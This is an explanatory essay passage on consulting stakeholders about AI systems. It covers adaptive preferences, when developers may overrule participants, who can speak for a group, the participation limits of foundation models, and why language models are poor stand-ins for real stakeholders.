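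But people can prefer realistic images for reasons other than prejudice. Women lead only about ten percent of the largest American companies, according to an essay from the Prindle Institute (2024). If AI images showed many more women in charge, people might not realise how unequal these jobs still are. In *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), participants tried several ways of generating images. One objected to racially diverse and mixed-gender pictures of Second World War soldiers, partly because they could give people misconceptions about racism. Participants overwhelmingly preferred another version that also showed a range of people, because its diversity seemed more authentic.

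Developers therefore need to know why people prefer an output. In Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Biases, AI's Only Human* (2026), Charlesworth distinguishes the false claim that women can't be computer programmers from the claim that they are unlikely to be, which may be accurate. A model that repeats the second claim can still be biased, because its answers depart from how we want society to be. Whether that claim belongs in an answer depends on the purpose. It is useful to someone studying employment, but a careers adviser should not use it to steer a girl away from programming.

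People who profit from a bias may also avoid finding out about it. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants played lenders who received an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who weren't White, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would earn the most. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. To find out whether sales records are fair, an employer should therefore not rely on the managers who assign the best accounts.

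People who want an unbiased model can want opposite things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that respondents often asked for AI to be neutral or objective, but some objected to a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others to a "woke/liberal" one. If developers reported only that people wanted neutrality, they would wrongly imply that respondents agreed.

### People who have adapted to unfair treatment

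People who are treated unfairly may come to expect it and stop objecting. Philosophers call preferences shaped in this way adaptive preferences. A claimant who for years has waited ten days for each reply may think four days is prompt, and may mark a message about a broken wheelchair as routine. If the office trains its model on her answers, people like her will continue to wait.

A claimant's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a target is fair. The office will learn more by asking what happened while she waited, such as whether she missed a medical appointment. It can also compare groups with different experiences. If long-term claimants mark 40 of 200 messages as urgent and new claimants mark 70, the long-term claimants may have lowered their expectations. But they may also have learned which delays are harmless, so the office should examine the messages the groups disagree on.

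The idea is easy to abuse because developers can apply it to any answer they dislike. If claimants say they prefer a slow reply from a person to a fast one from a machine, the office might decide that they have just got used to slow replies. It needs evidence for that explanation besides the answer itself. It could let some claimants use the faster service for a month and then let them choose between the two. If most went back to the slower service, the office would have little reason to think they preferred it only because they were used to it.

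### When developers may overrule the people they consult

*Position* (2026) separates the question of whose preferences a model represents from whether those preferences deserve to continue. According to the paper, a model that faithfully reproduced every group's typical view of women or outsiders would still be biased, and would offer a choice of biases.

Developers can reject a preference that would be unfair to other people, just as they can reject a factual claim that good evidence contradicts. If every salesperson at a firm wanted a model to turn away applicants over 50, their agreement would not justify doing so, because the harm would fall on the older applicants.

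Overruling people is harder to justify when they would bear the consequences themselves. The claimants who want to deal with a person would wait longer themselves, so they have a strong case for deciding whether the wait is worthwhile. If the office cannot afford enough staff, it should give that as its reason rather than argue that the claimants are mistaken about their own interests. Giving people more than they asked for is easier to defend. The office could answer messages about broken wheelchairs within a day even if long-term claimants had not called them urgent.

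Developers also have an interest in the outcome, and their record of objections and reasons may reveal it. Suppose the benefits office overruled claimants twelve times in a year, and each decision saved it money. Each reason might look sound on its own, but the pattern would justify asking someone outside the office to review them all.

### Who speaks for a group

A few participants can easily miss a problem that affects many people. If one in ten claimants is blind, five claimants chosen at random will include no blind person 59 percent of the time. A panel without a blind member would probably not mention that screen-reading software cannot open the office's letters. Inviting one blind claimant would help with that problem, but she may not know what the office's telephone menu is like for a deaf caller.

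Choosing people by group also has difficulties. Birhane and colleagues note that every invitation leaves someone out, typically people who are worst off, have trouble reading, have no spare time or don't belong to the right networks. The word "community" can also hide differences in power. The director of a disability charity may know hundreds of claimants but be reluctant to criticise an office that funds the charity.

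The office can reduce these problems by choosing people with different experiences of the service, paying them and offering to phone those who cannot attend. It can also ask participants to separate their own experiences from their beliefs about other people's, which are guesses until a survey confirms them.

### Models with users everywhere

Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that models adaptable to almost any task have a "participatory ceiling". Developers don't know all the uses in advance, so they cannot identify every stakeholder. They are also not accountable to any particular community, and participants cannot easily tell how their views affected a model after a complicated training process.

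Simply consulting more people would soon become impractical. If a company wanted separate panels for 50 countries, 20 uses and 10 groups of people, it would need

50 × 20 × 10 = 10,000 panels.

Ten thousand panels of ten people each would require 100,000 participants, and the company would still have to decide what to do when panels disagreed. A general survey is cheaper, but it has to ask broader questions and, like OpenAI's, may reach only people who read one language. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), a study of public participation at commercial AI labs based on 12 interviews, found that the labs' piecemeal approach gave participants no power to make decisions and had little lasting effect.

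Commercial expansion adds to the difficulty. One manager in Madaio and colleagues' study said their team had to support many languages and places at once, under pressure to release products faster. Sloane and colleagues add that a consultation loses value as the product spreads beyond the setting where people were consulted. For example, a company that consulted nurses in Toronto about a medical chatbot would learn little about how patients in rural Kenya describe pain.

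Suresh and colleagues propose consulting people closer to where a model is used. They compare a general-purpose model to the foundation of a house, and want to add a "subfloor" of shared rules, tools and oversight for one field, such as reproductive health, and then a "surface" of particular applications. Patients and clinicians could agree on tests that any fertility chatbot should pass. A clinic could then ask its own patients about the chatbot it planned to use, without repeating the work on the shared tests.

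This division of work is sensible, but it does not remove the ceiling. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that an adapted model inherits the limitations and biases of the original. If the underlying model tends to treat everyone seeking fertility treatment as married, the clinic can try to correct this with instructions, but it cannot retrain a model it does not control. It needs a way to report the fault to the company and a commitment that the company will respond. *Participatory AI* (2025) goes further and argues that methods of participation must change to suit large models, with the aim of making AI answerable to the communities it shapes.

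### Language models as stand-ins for people

ECHO pooled a language model's answers with those of students. Developers may be tempted to go further and replace people entirely, because simulating ten thousand stakeholders with a model costs much less than interviewing a hundred.

The evidence so far does not support using language models to stand in for stakeholders. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) notes that earlier studies had mixed results when they used language models to predict consumers' opinions of products and entertainment, and that training chatbots to be helpful and harmless can bias the preferences they express. The small models that Saakyan and colleagues tested were also unreliable at imitating annotators from different cultures.

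A model may also make a group look more uniform than it is. William Brady, a colleague of Charlesworth's, told Kellogg Insight that language models tend to give the most typical response. His example was a test that gives people four minutes to list ten words as different from one another as possible. Another Kellogg professor, Brian Uzzi, compared thousands of human scores with hundreds of thousands from AI models. People did better, and the models used a very narrow range of words. The test measured creativity rather than opinions, but the same tendency would hide disagreement within a group.

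Suppose 60 percent of disabled claimants would call a certain message urgent and 40 percent would not. A model that always gives the most likely answer will output "urgent" for all 100 simulated claimants. This matches the majority view, but the office would wrongly conclude that claimants agree and would not look into why 40 percent disagree.

Simulated people also cannot report facts that the model has never encountered. If one parent in twenty knows that parents miss appointments because the afternoon bus no longer runs, a child-welfare agency that interviews 30 parents at random has a 79 percent chance of reaching at least one who knows. If the timetable change is not in the model's training data or instructions, no number of simulated parents will reveal it. The model's output might suggest that transport is a problem, which would give the agency something to ask about, but only the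 parents or the bus company could confirm it.

Developers can still use simulated stakeholders to prepare for a consultation, for example to find confusing questions before real participants spend time on them. Anyone who wants to rely on simulated answers should first ask real members of the group some of the same questions, then compare the spread of answers as well as the average, and check whether the real people raised anything the simulated ones did not.
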